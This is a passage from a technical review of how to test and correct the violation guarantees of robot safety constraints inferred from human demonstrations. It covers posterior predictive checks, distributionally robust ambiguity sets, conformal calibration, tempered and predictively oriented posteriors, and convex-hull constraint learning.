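| Nominal level | Wall, all assumptions hold | Effective wall 1% closer for this robot | Beam, correlation ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 18% | 5% |
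| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 19% | 16% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 29% |

At a nominal 1%, the two faulty learners look similar. Under the beam, the posterior is too narrow but centred correctly, so a stricter limit makes the robot safer, though only gradually. At the wall, the violation rate levels off at 18% as the limit tightens, because even the farthest demonstrator's stop is sometimes too far for the loaded robot.

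Varying the size of each error shows how accurate an assumption has to be. With a wall at 12 metres and 20 demonstrators, moving the effective wall 6 millimetres closer doubles the violation rate from 1% to 2%. But the protocol covers only the errors the tester thought to include. Liu, Williams and Hannig raise this objection to simulation studies in general, whose conclusions don't readily extend to untested situations.

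### Why a few safe runs prove little

The sample size in such a test is the number of independent data sets, not the number of plans or trips. Suppose a tester infers one wall from 20 demonstrators. A robot whose effective wall is 1% closer then drives to its limit 1,000 times. Either every trip passes the effective wall or none does. The actual violation rate across data sets is 19%, so the tester has an 81% chance of seeing 1,000 safe trips.

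Different plans from the same posterior are usually less closely linked than this, but they still share its errors. If the tester checks $m$ plans for each data set, and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, then $N$ plans in total are worth only about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 data sets, 100 plans for each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 plans are worth about 40.

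Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, test coverage by repeating the learning itself. A person watches a robot and stops it when it becomes unsafe, and the algorithm infers a region of suspected unsafe states. Conformal prediction calibrates the region on examples, without a posterior. They aimed for regions that would miss at most 10% of future unsafe states. In a simple simulation, they built such a region 1,000 times, each time from 30 new unsafe points, and checked each region on 1,000 unsafe test points. Average coverage lay between the theoretical limits of 90% and about 96.5%, though the coverage of individual regions varied. In a simulated quadcopter task, they refitted a warning system 20 times and tested each fit on 500 flights. The rate of unsafe flights without a warning stayed within the guaranteed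 bound. Testing on 500 flights gives a precise rate for each fit, but 20 fits give only limited evidence of how that rate varies between fits.

Even if each run uses a fresh data set, ten safe runs would occur 90% of the time at a violation rate of 1% and 35% of the time at a rate of 10%. They therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of only 2.6.

A tester needs 29 safe runs to rule out violation rates above 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%, according to the formula for draws without a violation. But a test that allows no violations would usually reject a system whose rate is exactly the guaranteed 1%, because such a system completes 299 runs without a violation only 5% of the time. A better test allows some violations and compares their number with the number expected. A tester needs about 1,300 data sets to have a 90% chance of detecting that the rate is 2%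 instead of the guaranteed 1%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 110. Few laboratories could collect so many sets of human demonstrations, but a simulation can often supply them.

### Published tests of inferred constraints

Comparisons of stated and actual violation rates appear to be rare for constraints inferred from demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues came closest, but they compared their stated confidence in the constraint with a different kind of rate, the policy's violations per trajectory. Their simulated tests also used almost ideal demonstrators: expert agents trained with the true constraints, with any trajectories that violated them removed. These tests therefore can't show how the method performs when demonstrators sometimes break the rule. Two further tests used recordings of human drivers, with constraints on speed or distance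 between cars. The method outperformed its competitors, but the tests did not systematically vary how far the drivers departed from the model.

Other studies rank methods but have no promised violation rate to check them against. For example, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* divides the safety a method gains by the reward it gives up, and calculates a pessimistic cost that penalises methods with variable results. These measures help a designer choose between methods, but they don't show whether constraints are violated 1% of the time when the limit is set to 1%.

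*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) does compare the violation rate with a specified limit, though its constraint contains estimated quantities, such as the outcome under a different treatment, and doesn't come from demonstrations. The method consistently kept violations below the limit, but with a higher limit it fell back on standard care less often and found better solutions.

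### Checks on real demonstrations

With real demonstrations, nobody may know the true constraint, but a tester can still check whether the model predicts what people do. In a posterior predictive check, the tester sets some demonstrations aside and infers the constraint from the rest. The tester then draws constraints from the posterior, simulates new demonstrations and compares them with the ones held out. For a statistic $T$, such as the average stopping point, let $u$ be the probability that a simulated data set has a value at least as large as the observed one. The check raises an alarm if

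$$\min(u,\,1-u)$$

falls below a threshold such as 1%.

Suppose the wall is at 12 metres, but drivers stop only between 6 and 12 metres, with every point in that range equally likely. With 20 demonstrators, this doubles the robot's violation rate from 1% to 2%, because the farthest driver is now more likely to have stopped within millimetres of the wall. Detecting the change by counting violations would take about 1,300 data sets, but a posterior predictive check can detect it with 20 held-out drivers. Their average stop is about 9 metres, nearly four standard deviations from the model's prediction of about 6. Their farthest stop would look normal, so the check works only if the tester chooses a suitable statistic.

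Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how well different checks detect wrong models. They built 200 test cases from ten families of statistical models, including regressions, counts and time series. Each case had a correct program and a faulty one that ran without errors. There were 14 types of fault, such as a missing variable or a normal distribution for data with extreme outliers.

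| Check | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs and returns valid numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration | 5% | 5% |
| Diagnostics of the sampling algorithm | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
| Predictive density on held-out data | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive checks and sampling diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| Both of these and held-out density | 88% | 2% |

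Simulation-based calibration flagged correct programs as often as faulty ones. It generates its data from the program under test, so a program that is consistent with itself passes even if it doesn't describe the real data. The held-out density check measures the average log-probability that a program gives to new data, and fails the program if it scores clearly worse than the correct one. In practice nobody has the correct program, so the 88% detection rate is an upper bound. When Xu and colleagues replaced the correct program with the best model from an automated search, the combined checks still found 78% of the faults.

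These rates may not carry over to constraint learners, which the benchmark doesn't include. Even in the benchmark, the full set of checks caught only 26% of the programs that used the wrong formula to turn their inputs into a probability or rate, because the faulty programs often reproduced the statistics the checks tracked. Predictions that are too wide can also hide a fault. False alarms would probably exceed the 2% rate on harder models. Xu and colleagues excluded mixture models and Bayesian neural networks because the sampling algorithm failed on them even when the program was correct.

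Held-out demonstrations can also miss errors in safety constraints, because demonstrators seldom visit the places where a plan is risky. If one demonstrator in 200 uses a certain passage, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 held-out demonstrations goes through it. Yet if the passage is slightly shorter than the other routes, a planner may send the robot through it on every trip. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal an error about a place that no demonstrator had reason to visit, or about a heavy load that none carried.

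A tester can at least count the demonstrations that pass close to the riskiest part of each plan under similar conditions. If there are none, the computed risk there depends mostly on the prior and the shape of the hypothesis class. A good result on the other demonstrations is then weak evidence that the computed risk is accurate.

Supervised operation provides evidence from the places the robot goes. If a person can stop the robot before it does harm, the tester can add up the stated risks of the plans and compare the total with the number of interventions. Suppose 500 buildings each have their own demonstrations and one plan with a stated risk of 1%. The expected number of interventions is five, and twelve or more would occur only about 0.5% of the time if the stated risks were right. The same calculation would not work for 500 trips in one building, because the trips share a posterior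 and the same wall, so their outcomes are not independent. Sometimes a single contact is enough warning, as when the simulated arm hit a box that no candidate constraint could explain.

Interventions are also an imperfect record of violations. Feldman and colleagues note that a person may stop a robot early, so the labels reflect that person's caution. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, perceived violations generally outnumbered true ones. A cautious supervisor can therefore make a sound posterior look overconfident, and an inattentive one can hide real undercoverage. After an intervention, nobody knows for certain what the robot would have done next. Replaying a sample of the stopped trips in simulation, along with some the supervisor let continue, would help estimate both kinds of error.

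## Correcting the guarantee when the posterior cannot be trusted

If a test shows undercoverage and the designer knows which assumption caused it, the best remedy is to correct it. Otherwise the designer can require the robot's plans to be safe under every distribution near the posterior, calibrate the plans on past tasks, compute a different kind of posterior, or plan without one.

### Safety under every distribution near the posterior

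An ambiguity set is a collection of distributions that the planner treats as possible. Suppose it contains every distribution within distance $r$ of the learner's posterior, and the planner accepts a plan only if its violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution in the set. The prior-average guarantee then holds again if the set contains the posterior that the right prior and likelihood would give.

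With total-variation distance, the worst distribution in the set moves probability $r$ from constraints that the plan respects to constraints that it breaks. A plan with posterior violation probability $v$ then has a worst-case risk of $v + r$, so the limit on $v$ falls from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon - r$, as it does for an approximate posterior. If $r$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the planner has to reject every plan that breaks any candidate constraint, even one with zero posterior probability. In the wall example, the class includes walls just in front of the robot, so the robot can't move.

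Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2021), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a set that contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior is at most $r$. For a plan with posterior violation probability $v$, the worst-case risk is the largest $w$ that satisfies

$$w\log\frac{w}{v} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-v} \;\le\; r.$$

With a radius of 0.05, a posterior violation probability of 0.1% becomes 2.3% in the worst case. To keep the worst case at 1%, the planner must limit $v$ to about 0.0025%, which is 400 times stricter than the original limit. Shapiro and colleagues also derive an approximation for small radii, the mean plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations. It can badly underestimate the risk of rare violations: for the plan with a 0.1% violation probability, it gives 1.1% instead of 2.3%.

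A Kullback–Leibler set never rules out every plan, because some small enough $v$ always passes. But it can't contain a distribution that gives probability to a constraint the posterior has excluded, since the divergence would be infinite. So if the hypothesis class leaves out the true constraint, or one careless driver's stop has ruled out the true wall, the set won't account for it at any radius.

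Even when the distance can be chosen freely, it may not give the right correction. For example, the robot whose load moves its effective wall 1% closer only needs to stop slightly earlier. With 20 demonstrators, a Kullback–Leibler set of any size lets it drive at least as far as the farthest stop, where it violates its constraint 18% of the time. A total-variation set with a radius up to $\varepsilon$ does the same, and a larger one keeps the robot at its starting point.

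A designer needs a basis for choosing the radius. For an error in the prior, the designer can sometimes derive a limit directly. If the correct prior gives every constraint between half and twice the weight that the learner's prior gives it, the correct posterior probability of any set of constraints is at most four times the learner's. Limiting the computed risk to 0.25% then keeps the correct risk within 1%.

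The same reasoning shows why errors in the demonstrator model are harder to cover. If the likelihood of each demonstration could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the errors multiply, and the posterior could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 after 20 demonstrations, 7.3 after 100, and over 400 million after 1,000. The set would therefore have to grow as the learner collects more data.

Shapiro and colleagues try to estimate the radius from data, though their set is slightly different and surrounds the assumed distribution of the observations at each parameter value. One choice is the estimated divergence between the data and the model. Another is the smallest radius at which the set includes a distribution that makes the best decision for the observed data optimal. They tested both on a shop that orders stock for uncertain demand, using a model that assumed exponential demand when the true demand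 was truncated normal. With 20 observations, the smaller radius averaged 0.03 and cut the variance of the cost by 28% compared with ordinary Bayesian averaging, while raising the average cost by 3%. The larger radius averaged 0.34 and cut the variance by 43%, but raised the average cost by 20%. With this wrong model, a competing method that built its set directly around the data did better than theirs.

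The shop observes the demand it is uncertain about, but a constraint learner observes only behaviour, so an estimated divergence measures how well the model predicts the demonstrations. If all the demonstrators carried light loads, the model can predict them perfectly and the estimated radius will be close to zero, no matter how wrong the inferred limit is for a heavy robot.

More data doesn't solve this. *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets* (2024) defines a set of distributions for the observations by their average divergence under the posterior. As data accumulate, the set becomes a ball around the candidate nearest to the truth. In the two-corridor warehouse, a radius of 0.082 around the open-corridor candidate is enough to include the true distribution of the recordings, but that distribution doesn't determine whether a heavy robot may use the left corridor.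 *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals* (2023) builds its set from credible intervals instead, so if the intervals are too narrow, the set will be too small.

### Calibration on past tasks

Conformal calibration replaces trust in the posterior with a record of past outcomes. Suppose a company has sent robots into $N$ buildings. In building $i$, the farthest demonstrator stopped at $m_i$, and a survey later established the robot's true limit $\theta_i^*$. The company computes the ratio $R_i = \theta_i^*/m_i$ for each building, sorts the ratios, and takes the $k$-th smallest as its threshold $\tau$, where

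$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon(N+1) \rfloor.$$

In a new building, the robot drives to $\tau$ times the farthest stop. It goes too far only if the new building's ratio is below $\tau$. If the buildings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new ratio is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks. Therefore

$$\Pr(R_{N+1} < \tau) \;\le\; \frac{k}{N+1} \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

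The rule needs $k$ to be at least 1, so a 1% level requires at least 99 past tasks and a 0.1% level requires at least 999. With exactly 99 tasks at the 1% level, the threshold is the smallest recorded ratio.

This can correct errors that nobody has identified. Suppose every past robot carried a load that put its effective wall at 90% of the distance to the real one, and each building had 20 demonstrators. The smallest of 99 ratios would then be close to 0.9, and the next robot would stop about 10% short of the farthest demonstrator. The violation rate would be at most 1% instead of 88%, even though the learner's model still doesn't include loads.

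The 1% is an average over both the new task and the past tasks used to set the threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the bound may not hold for a particular calibration set. With 99 tasks, the resulting threshold has a 37% chance of a violation rate above 1% and a 14% chance of one above 2%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes a stronger certificate, which limits the risk for the particular calibration set used, with a stated confidence. If the threshold is again the smallest ratio, 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% requires 299 tasks.

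The average can also hide failures in a rare group of tasks, such as those with heavy loads, as it did for the building whose wall was unusually near. Mondrian conformal prediction addresses this by calibrating each group separately. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses it for learned constraints inside an optimiser, with separate guarantees for truly feasible and truly infeasible points. A separate 1% guarantee for heavy loads would need 99 past tasks of that kind.

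New tasks often differ from old ones. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three ways calibration data can fail to match later use: the cases were hand-picked, the system was updated after calibration, or an adversary who had seen the calibration set chose the test cases. For mild shifts, it recommends weighting each past score by how much more often similar cases will occur in future than they did in the past data, but this cannot help with kinds of cases that the past data lacks.

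Feldman and colleagues work out how much coverage their learned unsafe regions can lose. If the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states is $d$, the rate of missed unsafe states can rise from $\varepsilon$ to as much as

$$\varepsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

With 99 examples and a distance of just 1%, a nominal rate of 1% could become almost 3%. A simulation with a nominal miss rate of 5% varied how often a quadcopter started on each side of a room with obstacles. The miss rate stayed near 5% if the training data included starts on both sides, even in unequal numbers. If the data came from only one side, the miss rate rose significantly as starts on the other side became more common.

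A planner can cause such a shift. In another simulation by Feldman and colleagues, the original controller collided in 52% of runs. They learned a region meant to contain 90% of its unsafe states, then planned new routes around that region. The collision rate fell only to 32%, because collisions moved to obstacle corners outside the region. Since the new routes avoided the region, it contained none of the new controller's failures, and the 90% figure no longer applied. A second approach kept the original controller until its planned path entered the region, then steered towards a recorded safe trajectory. This kept the warnings calibrated and reduced collisions to 14%, although the calibration doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the safe trajectory in time.

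The designer can account for the planner by calibrating the whole procedure. For each past task, the designer runs the planner at a range of risk limits and records as the score the loosest limit for which that plan and all plans at stricter limits satisfy the true constraint. Each score then includes the effect of searching for a plan, which will also be present in the new task. But this method requires knowing the true constraint for each past task, because the outcome of one trip shows only whether one plan was safe.

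Missing violation labels are therefore a serious problem. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a learned constraint on trajectories in which a robot spilled something, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes a threshold set using unsafe actions, but careful demonstrators provide no such examples. Discarding tasks with unknown outcomes can also introduce error. If supervisors stop 5% of trips, and every stopped trip would have ended in a violation, a threshold calibrated to a 1% violation rate on the remaining trips could have a true rate of about 6%.

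Methods calibrated on unsafe examples limit the share of unsafe actions that the filter accepts, whereas a chance constraint limits the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. If half of a planner's proposed actions are unsafe, and the filter accepts 1% of the unsafe ones and 20% of the safe ones, about 5% of the accepted actions are unsafe.

*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests for exchangeability before planning. If the data fail the test, the planner switches to adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its margins after each error and keeps the average error rate over time near the target. This suits moving obstacles because the robot can observe their positions a moment later. With a hidden constraint, the robot may learn of an error only by violating the constraint. Many violations can also occur close together even when the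 long-run average is near the target.

### Tempered and calibrated posteriors

A different posterior needs no record of past violations, but it may calibrate the wrong quantity. The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\,p(\theta).$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the posterior stays equal to the prior. A value in between gives the evidence less weight, which makes sense if the learner has counted it too often.

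Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* how much a lower learning rate $\eta$ can help. They generated data from a flat line, with half of the points exactly on the line and random noise added to the rest. The model wrongly assumed the same noise everywhere and could fit polynomials of up to degree 50. With 100 points, ordinary Bayesian inference fitted a wavy curve and predicted badly, even though the flat line was in the model. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, chose $\eta \approx 0.4$ by testing how well the learner predicted the data in sequence, and it recovered a good fit. Treating $\eta$ as one more unknown in Bayes' rule did not lower it nearly enough.

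SafeBayes is designed to find the distribution in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. In the flat-line example, that distribution also best predicts the average outcome. In the warehouse, the closest candidate is that the corridor is open, which is false for heavy robots. If 30% of the recordings show the left corridor, an ordinary learner lets a heavy robot in after about 65 recordings. With $\eta = 0.4$, it does so after about 160.

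In the wall example, a lower learning rate makes the robot less safe from the start. The posterior spreads out beyond the farthest stop, so it considers distant walls more likely and lets the robot drive farther. The actual violation rate becomes

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/\eta},$$

which at a nominal 1% is 2% for $\eta = 0.5$ and 9.6% for $\eta = 0.1$. Nor does it help when a driver overshoots, because a likelihood of zero is still zero after the learner raises it to any positive power.

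Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, correct the width of the posterior without choosing a learning rate. Let $\bar m_n(\theta)$ be the average score of the $n$ observations, meaning the average derivative of their log-likelihood (its sign doesn't matter here). At the best fit this average is zero. Let $W_n(\theta)$ be the covariance matrix of the individual scores, estimated from the data. The new posterior is

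$$\pi(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; |W_n(\theta)|^{-1/2}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{n}{2}\,\bar m_n(\theta)^{\top} W_n(\theta)^{-1}\,\bar m_n(\theta)\Big)\,p(\theta).$$

This posterior assigns low probability to parameter values where the average score is far from zero compared with its observed variation. With enough data, it has the sandwich covariance, so its credible sets contain the nearest candidate at the stated rate. The construction also works with a loss function other than the log-likelihood, and the target is then the parameter value with the lowest expected loss. The method requires a unique best value, a sufficiently smooth loss and a reliable estimate of $W_n$. Frazier and colleagues applied it to problems with up to twenty parameters.

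In the earlier example, the learner assumed too small a standard deviation for 25 recorded limits. In the new formula, the assumed value cancels out and the observed one takes its place, which gives the posterior the correct width. But the calibration still applies only to the average limit, not to the limit of a robot with a particular load.

The method fails in the wall example. Every stop before the wall has the same score, $-1/\theta$, so the estimated covariance is zero and the formula divides by zero. When a constraint is made of discrete grid cells, the likelihood has no derivative with respect to it. A designer would have to replace such constraints with smooth approximations, which adds a modelling assumption.

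### Posteriors that aim at prediction

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change the target itself. An ordinary posterior eventually settles on the single candidate that predicts best, even if a mixture of candidates would predict better. Their posterior is the distribution $Q$ over candidates that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\int p(x_i \mid \theta)\,dQ(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}.$$

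The integral is inside the logarithm, so the formula scores the combined prediction of all candidates, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference averages the scores of their separate predictions. If one candidate is correct, both posteriors concentrate on it. If none is, the new posterior generally stays spread out, with each candidate weighted according to the share of the data it explains best.

This fixes the warehouse example, where an equal mixture of the open and closed corridors exactly predicts the share of left-corridor recordings. As recordings accumulate, the new posterior therefore gives each candidate a probability of about 50%, so a 1% chance constraint keeps the heavy robot out. The constraint also keeps out light robots, which are allowed to use the corridor, because the learner still can't tell the loads apart.

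The posterior probability that the corridor is closed approaches the share of demonstrators who carried heavy loads. If one in 200 did, it approaches 0.5%, and the heavy robot may enter. The posterior then describes the demonstrators well as a group, but it doesn't give the risk for this robot. If all the demonstrators carried light loads, a single candidate predicts them perfectly, so the posterior concentrates on that candidate just as an ordinary posterior would.

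McLatchie and colleagues also note that the new posterior has no simple rule for adding one more observation and generally no explicit formula. They propose a sampling algorithm, so a planner would have to check its chance constraint on approximate draws from the posterior. Their theory guarantees better predictions but does not guarantee that the posterior covers the true constraint at a stated rate.

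### Planning inside the range of the demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid the posterior altogether. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), describes a policy $\pi$, or way of behaving, by a vector $f(\pi)$ of feature expectations. These are the expected totals of features such as speed or closeness to other cars, with later moments counting less. The method assumes that each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals:

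$$\phi^{\top} f(\pi) \;\le\; \xi.$$

The learner knows neither the weights $\phi$ nor the limit $\xi$. But if two policies both satisfy the inequality, so does any policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, since

$$\phi^{\top}\big(\lambda f(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda) f(\pi_2)\big) \;\le\; \lambda\xi + (1-\lambda)\xi \;=\; \xi.$$

Every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations, the set of all such weighted averages, is therefore safe under any number of constraints of this form. CoCoRL computes the hull, writes its faces as linear constraints and looks for the highest-reward policy inside it. The demonstrators may have different and unknown goals, and they needn't pursue them optimally. The proof uses no prior and no model of how people choose.

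This caution can't be relaxed without more assumptions. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there is some set of goals and constraints under which all the demonstrations are optimal and that policy is unsafe. A policy outside the hull may be unsafe even if its total for every feature is lower than in the demonstrations, because a constraint could set a minimum speed as well as a maximum.

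They also show why inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward, can fail here. Suppose a robot may take a shortcut on at most half of its trips, and an optimal demonstrator takes it exactly half the time. Any reward that makes this behaviour optimal must give the two routes equal value. Taking the shortcut on every trip is then also optimal under that reward, even though it breaks the constraint.

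In simulated grids of 10 by 10 cells, the constraints limited how often an agent could visit certain cells. CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations their reward approached that of the best safe policy. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning all failed to learn safe policies, even the one that knew the demonstrators' true rewards. Copying the best demonstrated policy did as well as CoCoRL in the original environment, but was unsafe when the experimenters removed the randomness from the agent's movements.

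Lindner and colleagues ran a second test at a simulated road junction. They learned constraints from left and right turns and tested them on driving straight, or learned them among defensive drivers and tested them among aggressive ones. CoCoRL again kept the car safe, and needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards. When its optimiser found no policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. The inverse methods usually avoided crashes, but their policies violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. The demonstrations were synthetic and each setting had only five random seeds, so the results support the proof but provide little evidence about human drivers.

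The proof also assumes exact feature expectations, but a recording captures only one outcome of a policy. With ten features, three constraints, 200 policies and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's bound requires about 47,000 trajectories from each policy. This ensures with 95% confidence that no constraint is exceeded by more than 0.1, where the largest possible total cost is 10. Far fewer may suffice in practice, but a single drive along a route is much weaker evidence than the theorem needs.

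Like soft constraints, these constraints limit only averages, so the hull can include policies that collide as often as one of the demonstrators did. The demonstrations must also be safe and the features complete. In the wall example, staying within the demonstrated range may not protect the robot if a driver overshot or the robot carries a heavier load than the demonstrators did.
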